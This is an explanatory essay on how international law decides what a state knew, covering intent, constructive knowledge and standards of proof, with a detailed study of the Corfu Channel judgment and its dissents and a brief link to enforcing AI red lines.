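# How international law decides what a state knew, and what that offers AI red lines

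## What it means to say that a state knows something

The law of state responsibility determines when a state has broken an international obligation and what it owes as a result. A state can break most obligations regardless of what it knew or intended. It breaks a few only if it knew something, for instance that there was a danger in its waters or that another government would use its help unlawfully. Courts applying those rules have to decide what a state knew, even though a state is a legal construction that cannot itself perceive or remember anything, and the officials who could tell them usually work for the defendant.

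In the leading case, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible for mine explosions that struck two British warships, because Albania had known of the mines and warned nobody. Anyone trying to enforce an AI red line (a ban on a specified AI behaviour or use, whatever its benefits) against a government or company that pleads ignorance would likewise have to establish what it knew.

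Lawyers mostly take a state's knowledge to be the knowledge of particular people. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, treats "State A knows" as shorthand for saying that some human being whose conduct counts as the state's conduct knows. Domestic courts do much the same when they convict a company of a crime that requires a guilty mind. *‘Where is my mind?’*, an article by a law professor at Bocconi University, starts from the same premise, that a state has no mind "in any real sense", and adds that courts seldom need to find one. Lawyers agree that somebody's mind must count, but they disagree about whose should.

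### Most breaches need no guilty mind

The standard statement of the general rules is the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, written by the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) prints these ILC Articles with the Commission's commentary and later decisions that relied on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the rules on whose acts count as the state's cover the person or body concerned. Conduct includes failing to act, and according to the Commission, there are at least as many cases about omissions as about positive acts.

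Neither condition mentions knowledge, intention or carelessness. The Commission left them out on purpose because it separated primary rules, which place particular obligations on states (such as the duties not to torture and not to shelter armed bands), from secondary rules, which determine whether a state has broken an obligation and what follows. The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules. Each primary rule determines whether breaching it requires a certain state of mind, and the Commission declined to set even a presumption either way. According to the commentary, where the obligation itself contains no mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention".

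Treaties differ in whether a breach depends on what the state intended. A state that promises to enact a uniform law and does not enact it is in breach, whether its ministers forgot, misunderstood or refused. The Genocide Convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy a protected group, so killing without that intent is not genocide, whatever its scale. Rules that require intent in this way are rare. *‘Where is my mind?’* points out that even the laws of war do not generally require it of states, which can violate them by accident, although an individual normally commits a war crime only with intent.

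Many other obligations are duties of due diligence, under which a state must take the measures that could reasonably be expected to prevent a harm but is not strictly liable if the harm happens anyway. Milanovic insists that breaching such a duty is also a form of fault, comparable to negligence in domestic law, although a court measures the state's conduct against a standard and does not examine what anyone was thinking. Whether an act is attributable to a state has nothing to do with how much fault the obligation requires. A committee reviewing the award in an investment case against Argentina made this point in 2002, when it criticised the arbitrators for writing of "a strict liability of attribution".

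A state's knowledge matters mainly for three kinds of obligation. Duties to warn are the plainest case, since a state cannot warn of a danger it has not noticed. In the Corfu Channel judgment, the International Court of Justice made Albania's obligation to notify shipping depend on its having learned of the mines in time. Duties to prevent can also cover what a state should have known. In a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia, the Court read the Genocide Convention as requiring a state to act once it is aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk of genocide. The journalist Deb Amos reports in *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026) that the Court used a similar formula in its ruling of 19 November 2026 against Myanmar, finding that Myanmar "knew, or should have known" of such a risk and did nothing. The third kind of obligation concerns helping other states break the law.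 Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances", a phrase whose meaning lawyers still dispute.

### A cargo in port

An invented case helps to distinguish the different mental states. A coastal state's port authority, which is a public body and therefore part of the state, clears a shipment of crates that are declared as pump parts but hold rockets. Lorries carry the rockets inland to an armed group, which fires them at a neighbouring state, and the neighbour brings a claim. To keep the case simple, only the harbour master's state of mind matters.

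If a harbour master opened a crate and saw the rockets, she had actual knowledge of them. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Here, the crates do hold rockets, she believes that they do, and she has good grounds for believing it. Milanovic thinks this definition fits legal practice fairly well, except that lawyers care less than philosophers about the quality of the grounds. If she had correctly believed the rockets were there only because of dockside gossip, she might still be found to have known about them.

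Suppose the court doesn't have the open crate as evidence, no witness saw her look inside and no memo survives. The port's records still show that she moved the ship to the farthest berth, sent the ordinary dockers home and brought in a crew trained to handle explosives. Because nobody would take those precautions for pump parts, a court may well conclude that she knew. This is called inferred knowledge, but it is still actual knowledge, because her state of mind is the same and only the way of proving it has changed.

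Constructive knowledge covers what a state should have known but did not. In this version of the example, the harbour master did not suspect that the crates held rockets. But they weighed three times what pump parts weigh, the port's own rules required an inspection, and she stamped the papers unread at the end of a double shift. Under a rule that extends to what a state should have known, the court treats the state as though she had known about the rockets.

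Suppose instead that she noticed the weight, suspected weapons, and told the inspectors to leave the crates shut so that she could later swear she had never seen inside. This is wilful blindness. As in constructive knowledge, she never found out what was in the crates, but unlike the tired harbour master, she had a suspicion and chose not to find out. Milanovic therefore classes wilful blindness with the forms of fault that depend on what an official really thought, and argues that Article 16 should cover it.

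Intent concerns what a person meant to bring about. A harbour master who clears the crates so that the group can attack has direct intent, even if she expects a customs post inland to stop the lorries. Milanovic's parallel is an untrained gunman who fires at a man five hundred metres away and will probably miss, but still intends to kill him. If the harbour master wants only her bribe but is practically certain that the rockets will be used, many legal systems also call this intent, usually "indirect" or "oblique" intent. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, likewise counts a person as intending a consequence if she is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Legal systems differ more when she is less than nearly certain. If she saw only a real chance of an attack and went ahead regardless, common lawyers would call this recklessness,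 whereas many continental systems would still call it intent. An argument about whether a rule requires "knowledge" or "intent" can therefore be partly about vocabulary, because on the wider view of intent, knowing that a result is practically certain is one way of intending it.

Knowledge also has to be knowledge of something. The harbour master might know what the crates contain but not who will collect them, or know both but not that the group is planning an attack. The attack is a special problem because, when she stamps the papers, it has not happened and depends on what other people decide. Milanovic argues that "knowing" such a thing can only mean foreseeing it with a high degree of probability, so the difference between knowing of the attack and knowing of a risk of attack is one of degree. By contrast, the presence of rockets in a crate, or of mines off the Albanian coast, is an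 existing fact that does not depend on a later decision. A state's knowledge of another government's plans is therefore less certain than its knowledge of what is in its own harbour.

### Proving what an official knew

Lawyers divide evidence into direct and circumstantial. A docker's testimony that he watched the harbour master open the crate is direct evidence that she looked inside. The far berth and the explosives crew are circumstantial evidence, because they are other facts from which a court infers the one in dispute. The distinction is less clear for states of mind, because nobody can observe a belief. Even the docker's testimony requires a short inference from what she saw to what she understood. The need for inference does not make circumstantial evidence inferior. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court noted that all legal systems admit it, and gave it special weight where a series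 of linked facts leads logically to one conclusion.

The burden of proof decides who loses if a fact stays unproved. Normally it rests on the party alleging the fact, here the neighbour. If the judges finish the case unable to say whether the harbour master knew, and the rule requires that she did, the neighbour's claim fails. This is so even though the rockets passed through the port. The Court held in 1949 that a state's control of its territory by itself "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". *Corfu Channel Case*, a contemporary note on the judgment, remarked that the Court's different treatment of the types of evidence had nevertheless shifted the burden in practice. That is partly right, since a government facing a strong circumstantial case has good reason to produce an answer. But this pressure is not a burden of proof, because the claimant still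 loses if the answer leaves the judges in real doubt.

How sure the judges must be is a separate question, called the standard of proof. In an ordinary civil suit in a common-law country, a fact need only be more likely than not. The Court set a much higher standard for Albania's knowledge and accepted inferences only if they "leave no room for reasonable doubt". By that standard, the far berth alone would not prove that the harbour master knew, because the nearer berths may have been full. Each fact is weak evidence on its own, but few innocent explanations fit the far berth, the explosives crew and the dockers sent home together.

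In the Myanmar case, the Court applied the same kind of reasoning to intent instead of knowledge. By nine votes to six, it declared itself "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenting judges did not doubt that those forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the events, so genocidal intent could not be inferred. The layout of the judgment suggests that most of the effort in such cases goes into weighing evidence. *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) covers the burden of proof in one paragraph and the standard of proof in another, then devotes forty-nine to how much weight the various kinds of evidence deserved.

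### "Must have known" and "should have known"

Inferred and constructive knowledge are easy to confuse in English. "She must have known" is an inference that she did know, because the berth and the crew leave no other explanation. "She should have known" criticizes her conduct, and can be true even if she knew nothing. The legal texts use such similar phrases that a hurried reader could take them for the same test. The Corfu Channel judgment contains "knew, or ought to have known", in a sentence denying that control of territory proves either. The Commission's commentary, in the United Nations volume, later summarized the case as holding that Albania "knew, or must have known" of the mines.

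In the port example, if the neighbour has to prove knowledge, the port state wins by making the harbour master's ignorance believable. It can say that she was new, had worked sixteen hours, and hadn't been told about the weight limits. Under a should-have-known rule, the port state loses if it gives the same account, because the neighbour's allegation is that an exhausted official skipped a compulsory inspection. The port state would have to argue instead that a competent authority would also have missed the rockets.

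Some evidence can support both the argument that someone knew and the argument that she should have known. The harbour master may have noticed the excess weight of the crates, and she also ought to have noticed it. A court that finds her conduct disgraceful but cannot quite infer that she knew may be tempted to write that she must have known when it means that she should have, which lowers the standard without admitting it. Psychology gives some reason to take the temptation seriously. Milanovic describes experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people read about someone whose action had a foreseen side effect. Asked to choose between "intentional" and "unintentional", most called the side effect intentional when it was harmful, but not when it was beneficial. When later experiments offered more labels, people most often chose "knowingly", so the first result was partly due to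 offering only two options. Researchers still disagree about whether blame drives these judgments or follows from them, and judges, who must publish reasons, may not respond as survey subjects do. Still, if blame can influence a finding about what was in someone's mind, a court has good reason to state whether it is finding that she knew or that she should have known.

The outcome of the Bosnian case of 2007 depended partly on what knowledge the International Court of Justice required. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro, had supported the Bosnian Serb forces who committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. Complicity required at least that its authorities had been aware of the killers' specific intent, and the Court found no proof that they were "clearly aware" that genocide was under way or imminent. For the duty to prevent, it was enough that they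 had been aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk of genocide. The Court held the state responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, but not for complicity.

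## How the Court concluded that Albania knew of the mines

The North Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from Albania, and part of it lies in Albanian waters. On 15 May 1946, an Albanian battery near the port of Saranda fired between 12 and 20 rounds towards two British cruisers, *Orion* and *Superb*, as they sailed through. None of the shots hit. Britain protested that its ships had a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign vessels use an international strait without permission if they pass peacefully. Albania replied that the ships needed permission. In August, Britain warned that its warships would return fire in future. The Admiralty then asked its Mediterranean commander whether any ships had used the channel since, because the government wanted to know whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves". He answered that none had, but four would go through on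 22 October.

### The explosions and the sweep

On that day, the cruisers *Mauritius* and *Leander* and the destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* left the port of Corfu and steamed north in single file. They kept to a lane that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in October 1944 and checked again in January and February 1945, without finding any. *Mauritius*, in the lead, got through. At about 2:55 p.m., outside the Bay of Saranda, *Saumarez* struck a mine. *Volage* took her in tow and struck another, but still brought her back to Corfu. Britain's claim and The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949) both put the losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. Later accounts give slightly different death tolls, 45 in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, an unofficial summary of the judgment, and 46 in Ibro's *The Corfu Channel Incident in the International Court of Justice*.

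On 13 November, British minesweepers returned against Albania's express wishes and cut loose 22 mines in the same lane. They were German GY mines, which float on a cable anchored to the seabed and explode when a hull touches them.

Albania's lawyers accepted that somebody had laid the minefield recently, but suggested that it had gone in after 22 October and that the destroyers had hit something else, such as drifting mines left over from the war. Three court-appointed experts, naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, reported that a mine would look much the same on 23 October as on the 21st, so the mines' condition could not show whether they were laid before or after the 22nd. However, the damage to the ships ruled out drifting mines and matched a moored mine holding about 600 pounds of explosive, like those the sweepers had found. On Albania's theory, at least two mines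 of that power had survived three sweeps and lain close together until the destroyers hit both, and somebody had then laid a field of similar mines at the same spot within three weeks. The International Court of Justice found this too improbable to accept. Badawi Pasha (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, agreed with the majority up to this point but rejected its later finding that Albania knew of the mines.

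### Who laid the mines

Britain made three accusations, each less serious than the one before: that Albania had laid the mines, that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's agreement, and that Albania had known about them no matter who had laid them.

Britain hardly argued that Albania had laid the mines. Albania pointed out that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain kept the charge in its final submissions but offered no evidence for it, and the Court said the charge needed no further attention. Ečer (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer*, thought the Court should have explicitly rejected so grave an accusation. Ečer was a Czechoslovak law professor whom Albania had chosen to sit in the case, as it was entitled to do because the bench had no Albanian judge.

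Britain put most of its effort into the accusation of collusion. It alleged that two Yugoslav warships, the *Mljet* and the *Meljine*, left the Yugoslav port of Šibenik on about 18 October with GY mines on board and laid them off Saranda, at Albania's request or with its acquiescence. The main witness, Karel Kovacic, a former lieutenant-commander in the Yugoslav navy who had since left the country, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the two ships in a cove at Šibenik, and that the ships had left and returned a few days after the explosions. He also said that a Yugoslav officer, whom he refused to name, had told him that the mines went into Albanian waters.

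In January 1949, the Court sent two of its experts to Šibenik to test Kovacic's story. They moored a ship of the same class in the cove, waited until the light matched that of the October afternoon, and went past in a launch. They found that a witness in the launch could have seen mines being loaded, which was the most important thing Kovacic claimed to have seen for himself. The witness could not have seen whether the mines were freshly painted, because the hills put the cove in shade. From the house where Kovacic said he had seen the ships again that evening, the experts could not see the cove at all. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* (Krylov, 1949) concluded that the visit had deprived the testimony of any value, which goes too far given what the experts found about the loading.

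The testimony failed mainly because Kovacic had not seen the ships reach Albania. Even if he was right about everything he saw, he had seen only two ships take on mines, leave, and come back. Britain relied on the unnamed officer for what they did in between, but he had not taken part either and was repeating what another officer had told him. Krylov called this "hearsay in the second degree". The Court left open whether Kovacic was sincere and held that so grave a charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

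Britain also relied on the close ties between Albania and Yugoslavia, which had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance on 9 July 1946. It argued that Yugoslavia would inconceivably have mined its ally's waters without telling Albania, and that no other neighbouring state had GY mines. The Court answered that an alliance, however close, does not show that the allies committed a crime together. Britain also had not proved that Yugoslavia possessed any GY mines. German records showed that some were at Trieste in April 1945, but not who took them afterwards. According to the experts, every mine had a number stamped on its bottom plate and the Germans had kept index cards of the details, so the cards for the Adriatic, if found, might have shown where these mines came from.

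*Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo* (1949) gives a further reason for not blaming Yugoslavia, which was not a party to the case. An international court's authority depends on the consent of states, so it should not judge the conduct of a state that has not appeared before it. One of Albania's lawyers suggested that Greece might have laid the mines, but admitted that he had no proof. The Court concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

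### From control of the waters to knowledge

That left the accusation that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court accepted it, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A state's control over its waters does not by itself prove that it knew of mines there, or shift the burden of proof.
2. Because that control keeps the victim away from direct evidence, the victim may rely more freely on inference.
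3. An inference of knowledge must leave no room for reasonable doubt.
4. Albania was watching the channel closely when somebody laid the mines, and its behaviour afterwards is hard to square with ignorance.
5. Lookouts on the coast would have seen the ships that laid them.
6. Albania therefore knew.

The Court said that a state in control of waters where something unlawful happens may have to explain it, and cannot avoid this simply by replying that it knows nothing. Up to a point, the state may even have to say what it did to find out.

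Krylov objected to the reliance on inference. He doubted that indirect evidence could ever establish one state's responsibility to another, because such a finding affects a state's honour and its standing among nations. The Court replied in its judgment that international tribunals, like national courts, already used such evidence. Azevedo agreed with the majority that indirect evidence could be used, although he too thought that Britain had failed to prove knowledge. He observed that courts pass even death sentences on indirect evidence, and thought that an international court would go too far by insisting on eyewitnesses. Accepting Krylov's objection would also have made a case like this one nearly impossible to prove, because the only possible eyewitnesses on the shore were Albania's own guards.

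The judges mostly agreed on how strong the inference had to be. Britain's counsel argued that proof beyond reasonable doubt was enough, even if it did not absolutely exclude some other explanation. Albania's counsel replied that knowledge had to be the only possible explanation. Ečer took a position between them, requiring knowledge to be the only *rational* conclusion. If the evidence allowed two, he would have chosen the innocent one, because international law presumes that states act lawfully. Badawi Pasha borrowed a similar test from legal scholarship, under which circumstantial proof succeeds only if any other explanation would require circumstances "wholly astonishing, unusual and contrary to the way of the world". It is hard to think of a case that would pass the majority's test but fail Ečer's or Badawi Pasha's. The dissenters mostly objected that the evidence against Albania did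 not pass any of these tests.

Badawi Pasha also objected that the Court had inferred knowledge from facts Britain had put forward as evidence of collusion, namely Albania's behaviour and the view from the coast. The Court had found Britain's case for collusion no better than conjecture. He thought it inadmissible to say that this evidence was too weak to prove collusion but strong enough to prove the knowledge that collusion would have implied. Without collusion, Albania could have known only if its coastguards had seen the minelaying, and he wanted something close to physical proof that they had.

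The Court answers him in one sentence of its judgment, saying that the facts relevant to knowledge may differ from those relevant to connivance. A stronger answer is that colluding in an act requires knowing of it, but knowing of it doesn't require colluding, so evidence can prove that someone knew without proving that they took part. If burglars spend two hours drilling through the wall of a night porter's office, he almost certainly heard them, but that does not show that he let them in.

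Even so, his objection affected the rest of the argument. Because the Court said that it was looking for knowledge "independently of any connivance", it could not use a lingering suspicion of a deal between Albania and Yugoslavia to fill gaps in the evidence about the lookouts. Britain had made those gaps harder to ignore because its counsel, according to Badawi Pasha, conceded in his closing speech that the coastal authorities might have neither seen nor heard anything. The concession was consistent with the theory that the two governments had arranged the minelaying between their capitals, but it was a problem for the theory that the Court adopted.

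### Albania's behaviour before and after the explosions

The Court first looked at how closely Albania had been watching the channel. In notes to Britain in May and June 1946, Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission, and mentioned a "General Order" under which the coastal commander had fired towards the two cruisers. On 29 October, a week after the explosions, a tug and barges belonging to UNRRA, the United Nations' relief agency, also came under fire in these waters. Albania's delegate to the Security Council had described his country's vigilance. Both sides agreed that the minefield was new, so somebody must have laid it during this watch, and the Court considered Albania's plea of ignorance "*a priori* somewhat improbable".

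Ečer replied that the diplomatic notes proved only that Albania believed it had a right to control who entered its waters, as any government might. Badawi Pasha suspected that the guards were looking out for Greeks landing from small boats, which differs from noticing ships some way offshore at night. Both points have some force, but the guards evidently watched for larger vessels too. Albania had fired towards two cruisers in May, and the lookouts at St George's Monastery, on a hill south of Saranda, reported the British squadron almost two hours before *Saumarez* was hit.

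The Court also noted the testimony of Captain Ali Shtino, who had stood in for the commander of the coastal defences for about two weeks just before the explosions. He said that the lookout posts were to report every movement in the channel to him, and that the Albanians would take no action. The judgment quotes this order without explaining what it proved. Ečer guessed that the majority had read it as an instruction to leave the minelayers alone. He pointed out that the captain had been answering questions about the gunfire in May, and that the order was meant to prevent another such incident. His reading is more natural, particularly because Britain had since threatened to shoot back. But it does not help Albania much, because on either reading the posts had orders to report every movement.

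The Court was struck mainly by omissions in Albania's conduct after the explosions. On 13 November, the day of the British sweep, Albania telegraphed the Secretary-General of the United Nations to protest against the British ships in its waters, but did not mention the minefield. It repeated the complaint on 27 November without protesting against the minelaying, even though laying mines in its waters without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It did not warn shipping about the mines. It held no investigation, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry. The Court thought this behaviour did not fit with ignorance of the minelaying, but would make sense if Albania had known of it and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

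Ečer disputed the facts. He said Albania first learned that Britain had found a minefield from a British note of 9 December. Albania replied on 21 December, expressing profound regret and condemning the minelaying as inhuman. He added that Albania could reasonably have left it to the international mine clearance board in London to warn shipping. The Court said instead that Albania was "fully aware" of the discovery when it sent its telegrams of 13 and 27 November, but did not say how it knew this. For the first telegram, this is doubtful, because the minesweepers worked from about nine in the morning until almost nightfall on the 13th, and the telegram may have left before anyone in Tirana, the capital, knew what they had found. Albania is much less likely to have been unaware by the 27th, because the sweep had taken place close to the shore, with a frigate standing by in the channel and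 a large covering force to the west.

Other dissenters accepted that Albania had stayed silent but offered innocent explanations. Krylov pointed out that the Albanian government was new and had no diplomatic experience and no experts in international law. Judge Zoričić made much the same point in a declaration printed with the judgment. Badawi Pasha noted that people wrongly accused of a crime often look guilty, some because they are embarrassed and others because they protest too much. He thought that states were even harder to read, since their actions result from deliberation and compromise, and sometimes from foreign advice. Not all of Albania's behaviour was suspicious. Azevedo remarked that Albania had complained to the United Nations, and that those with something to fear do not usually ask the authorities for help. Shortly before the sweep, Albania had also said that it did not mind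 Britain clearing the navigation channel, and had proposed a joint commission to agree on where the channel ran. According to Ečer, Britain never answered this proposal. The majority mentions the proposal only later, when considering whether the sweep was lawful.

These explanations matter because Albania was responsible only if it knew of the mines before the destroyers reached them on 22 October, and most of the behaviour that the Court found suspicious came afterwards. If Albania had first learned of the minefield in mid-November and immediately suspected Yugoslavia, its closest ally, it would have had good reason to complain about the Royal Navy, say nothing about who laid the mines, and avoid an investigation that might embarrass its ally. It could therefore have behaved the same way without having known of the mines on 22 October.

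So silence afterwards is, on its own, poor evidence of knowledge beforehand. The Court wrote only that Albania's attitude "could be explained" by knowledge and a wish for secrecy. The Court's unofficial summary changes this to "could only be explained", which is a much stronger claim and, given the alternative just described, a mistaken one. The majority did not need the stronger claim, because it treated Albania's behaviour and the view from the coast as corroborating each other. If the lookouts very probably saw the minelaying, Albania's silence makes it more probable still, since a government whose lookouts had missed everything would have been more likely to protest and investigate. But the silence only adds to a case that has to be strong already, and most of that strength had to come from what the lookouts could see.

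### What the lookouts could see

The minelayers placed the mines in two careful rows, which would stop any ship drawing about ten feet or more from passing through the channel or entering the Bay of Saranda. The experts estimated that this work kept them in the waters between Cape Kiephali in the north and St George's Monastery in the south for two to two and a half hours. At one point, they must have passed about 500 metres from the coast. Albania itself said it had lookouts at both the cape and the monastery.

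In their first report, on 8 January 1949, the experts were certain that the Albanians would have noticed the minelaying in daylight, but less sure about the night. In listening tests at a naval base, they could faintly hear mines moving along a ship's rails from about 1,200 metres and the splash of a mine from about 650 metres, but only on a quiet night. Because the report did not seem entirely conclusive, the Court asked the experts to go to Saranda and run tests there.

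Two of them carried out the test on the evening of 28 January, under a clear sky with no moon. One climbed to the monastery with the naval experts of the two governments. The other sailed along the line of the eastern row of mines in an unlit 27-metre motor ship. The ship lay very low in the water and had no bridge or funnel, so it was harder to spot than most minelayers, which would normally give off smoke and show some light while working. The watchers heard the engine at 1,800 metres. They first saw the ship at 670 metres (570 in the judgment), then lost it behind some trees. They saw it clearly again at about 800 metres and kept it in sight until it was about 1,900 metres away.

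Albanian officials had told the experts that afternoon that the soldiers at the monastery slept at night and watched the sea only by day. When the party climbed the hill in the dark, two soldiers with rifles stopped them. The experts remarked that this did not quite fit what the officials had said. However, the encounter shows little about how the post worked more than two years earlier.

The experts reported that it was "indisputable" that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and lookouts with binoculars were keeping a normal watch at the cape, the monastery and Denta Point, a headland between them. Denta Point has the best view, over the whole strait and bay. The experts landed there and found trenches, machine-gun posts and an Albanian newspaper from September 1948, which suggested that soldiers had used the position until about then. But the Court accepted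 that nobody had proved anyone was there in October 1946, and it relied on narrower findings about the other two posts. Lookouts at the cape would have seen the minelayers if they had worked from north to south, and lookouts at both the cape and the monastery would have seen them if they had worked from the south.

Without Denta Point, the distances look much less damaging to Albania. The minelayers passed 500 metres from the coast, but Britain had not proved that anyone was on guard along that stretch. Krylov and Zoričić both noted that the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery, slightly beyond the distance at which the watchers in the test had lost sight of the ship. The cape was several kilometres away. Krylov added that the watchers knew exactly when the ship had left Saranda and were looking out for it, unlike a sentry on an ordinary night. Zoričić thought that lookouts at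 the two remaining posts could at most have seen ships go by, and would have had no way of knowing that the ships were about to lay mines.

The majority's best reply to Zoričić is that the ships were there for two hours. A sentry might have ignored a passing ship, but probably not unknown ships manoeuvring for that long at night, in a strait where Albania demanded permission even to pass. The sentries also had orders to report every movement.

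Badawi Pasha concentrated on gaps in the evidence. The minelaying could have happened on any night between 15 May, when *Orion* and *Superb* had passed through safely, and 22 October, so nobody could say what the weather had been like. Nor had anyone proved that the lookouts kept watch all night. He said the experts had established what would have happened under certain conditions, and the Court could not treat this as proof of what had happened without knowing whether those conditions were met. The judgment contains no direct answer to this, but the experts' first report contains a partial one. To place the rows so accurately, the minelayers had to take bearings from landmarks on the coast. This required reasonably good visibility, and it is easier to see a ship from the coast than to see the coast from a ship. Weather bad enough to hide the ships would therefore probably have prevented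 them from laying that minefield, though this does not show whether the lookouts were keeping watch.

The judgment does not mention another gap. On 12 February 1949, in reply to questions from members of the Court, the experts went through the routes the minelayers could have taken. On one route, the ships came from the south, laid the mines from north to south, and left towards the south. Lookouts at the cape would not have seen them, and lookouts at the monastery might not have either. Only a post at Denta Point was sure to have noticed. The ships would have passed through the watched waters twice, giving the monastery more than one chance to see them, so the route does not make it likely that Albania was ignorant. But the Court required an inference that left no room for reasonable doubt, and on this route the view from the two proven posts does not meet that standard. Ships from Yugoslavia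 would have come from the north, but the Court had already declined to find that Yugoslavia sent any.

The majority concluded from Albania's behaviour and the view from the coast that nobody could have laid the minefield "without the knowledge of the Albanian Government". This is a reasonable view of what probably happened, but the route from the south makes it harder to accept that the evidence excluded all reasonable doubt.

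### Whether Albania knew in time to warn

To be responsible, Albania also had to have known of the mines early enough to act. Its counsel accepted that if Albania had learned of the operation before 22 October, in time to warn shipping, "her responsibility would be involved". The two governments therefore disagreed about the facts, not about what Albania should have done if it knew.

The International Court of Justice held that Albania had a duty to notify shipping in general of the minefield in its waters and to warn the British squadron as it approached. The Court based these duties on general principles: basic humanity, the freedom of ships to travel by sea, and a rule that no state may "allow knowingly" the use of its territory to infringe another state's rights. It could not rely on the 1907 Hague Convention about mines, which applied only in wartime.

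Badawi Pasha insisted that the Court had to establish when Albania learned of the mines, because otherwise it could not tell whether Albania still had time to act. The majority avoided the question by assuming that the mines were laid on the latest possible date, the night of 21 to 22 October. This assumption was the most favourable to Albania, since any earlier date would have given it longer to act. With the mines laid that late, Albania might not have had time to issue a general notice to shipping. But the post at St George's Monastery reported the British ships to the coastal commander at about one o'clock in the afternoon, almost two hours before *Saumarez* struck a mine. In the Court's view, this was ample time to warn the ships, and Albania attempted nothing.

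This argument works only if Albania knew of the mines by the middle of that day. Its silence in November cannot show that it did, because a government can keep quiet about something it has just discovered. The timing therefore depends almost entirely on whether the lookouts saw the ships on the night the mines were laid, and whether the government knew what they saw. The Court assumes the second point without comment.

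Krylov thought that even if Albania had known, its coastguards had neither the time nor the technical means to warn the squadron. He did not explain which means they lacked, and the Court called a warning "perfectly possible" without saying how they could have given one. Azevedo suggested that the Albanians might have considered a signal useless, because Britain's note of August had already rejected their attempts to control the channel. That could explain why they did not order the ships to turn back, but it is a poor excuse for not telling them about mines, because the captains would have wanted to know about those whatever they thought of Albania's claims.

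### The votes and the compensation

The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. The judgment does not list each judge's vote on each point, but Azevedo's reasoning suggests that he was probably among the eleven, although he called his opinion a dissent. He did not think Britain had proved that Albania knew of the mines, but he held Albania responsible for negligence because it had organised a coastal watch and failed to put lookouts in the most suitable places, Denta Point in particular. If he did vote with the majority, at most ten of the sixteen judges accepted that Albania had known. Krylov rejected the charge of negligence because he found no fault in how a small country with limited resources had organised its guards. He also noticed that some of his colleagues blamed Albania because it watched the coast so closely that it must have known of the mines, while others blamed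 it for not watching closely enough.

Albania in turn complained that Britain had violated its sovereignty, first by sending a squadron through the channel on 22 October and then by sweeping for mines on 13 November. The Court rejected the first complaint by fourteen votes to two, even though Britain had sent the ships partly to test how Albania would react. Britain had refused, on grounds of secrecy, the Court's request for the naval orders for the passage, known as XCU. The Court drew no conclusion against Britain from this refusal, because what the ships did was consistent with innocent passage. It unanimously upheld the second complaint. Britain said it had needed to secure the mines as evidence before the minelayers or the Albanians could remove them, but the Court replied that a right to enter another state's territory to collect evidence would in practice belong only to the most powerful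 states. It treated its declaration that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty as a sufficient remedy. It still used the 22 mines as evidence, and without them it could hardly have established that there was a minefield.

Britain claimed £875,000: £750,000 for *Saumarez*, £75,000 for *Volage*, and £50,000 for pensions and other expenses arising from the deaths and injuries. Albania first argued in its last oral statement that the Court had no power to fix the amount. The Court decided by ten votes to six that it had this power but needed to hear more about the figures. *Corfu Channel Case* records that the Court set dates in June, July and August 1949 for the two governments to submit their observations. Khan recalls in *The Reminiscences of Zafrulla Khan* that the Court later assessed the damages with the help of another group of experts. According to Ibro, the two countries still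 failed for decades to settle the dispute.

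## Proof when the accused state controls the evidence

Britain could sweep the Corfu Channel for mines, but it could not read Albania's watch logs or choose which sentries to question. Most states that accuse another have the same difficulty, because the accused government employs the witnesses, keeps the files and decides who may enter. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) responded by letting Britain rely more freely on inference. It could have gone further by counting withheld evidence against the state that withheld it, or by making that state prove its innocence. Lawyers often treat these three approaches as one because they all help the accusing state, but they can produce different results on the same evidence.

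### Inference, withheld evidence and the burden of proof

Suppose the neighbour in the invented port example can prove that the ship went to the farthest berth and that a crew trained to handle explosives unloaded it. The neighbour also asks for the port's inspection log, but the port state refuses to hand it over.

If the judges do no more than allow a freer use of inference, the neighbour may build its case on the berth and the crew, but the missing log adds nothing to that case. The judges do not hold the lack of a witness from inside the port against the neighbour, because it could hardly have found one.

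Judges who draw an adverse inference treat the refusal itself as evidence. A government would normally produce a log that cleared its harbour master, so they conclude that the log probably contains something damaging, and weigh that alongside the evidence about the berth and the crew. The refusal is weaker evidence if the state had another reason for secrecy, and it shows very little if the same log records the movements of the state's submarines.

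Shifting the burden of proof adds no evidence, so it matters only if the judges still cannot decide at the end of the case whether the harbour master knew. The neighbour would normally lose at that point, but with the burden shifted the port state loses instead, even though nobody has shown that she knew.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ majority adopted only the freer use of inference, and neither shifted the burden of proof nor lowered the standard. The ICJ already hears almost any kind of evidence, so Britain gained mostly from how the judges treated missing evidence. A gap in a claimant's evidence usually counts against the claimant, but Britain could hardly be blamed for not calling Albanian sentries as witnesses.

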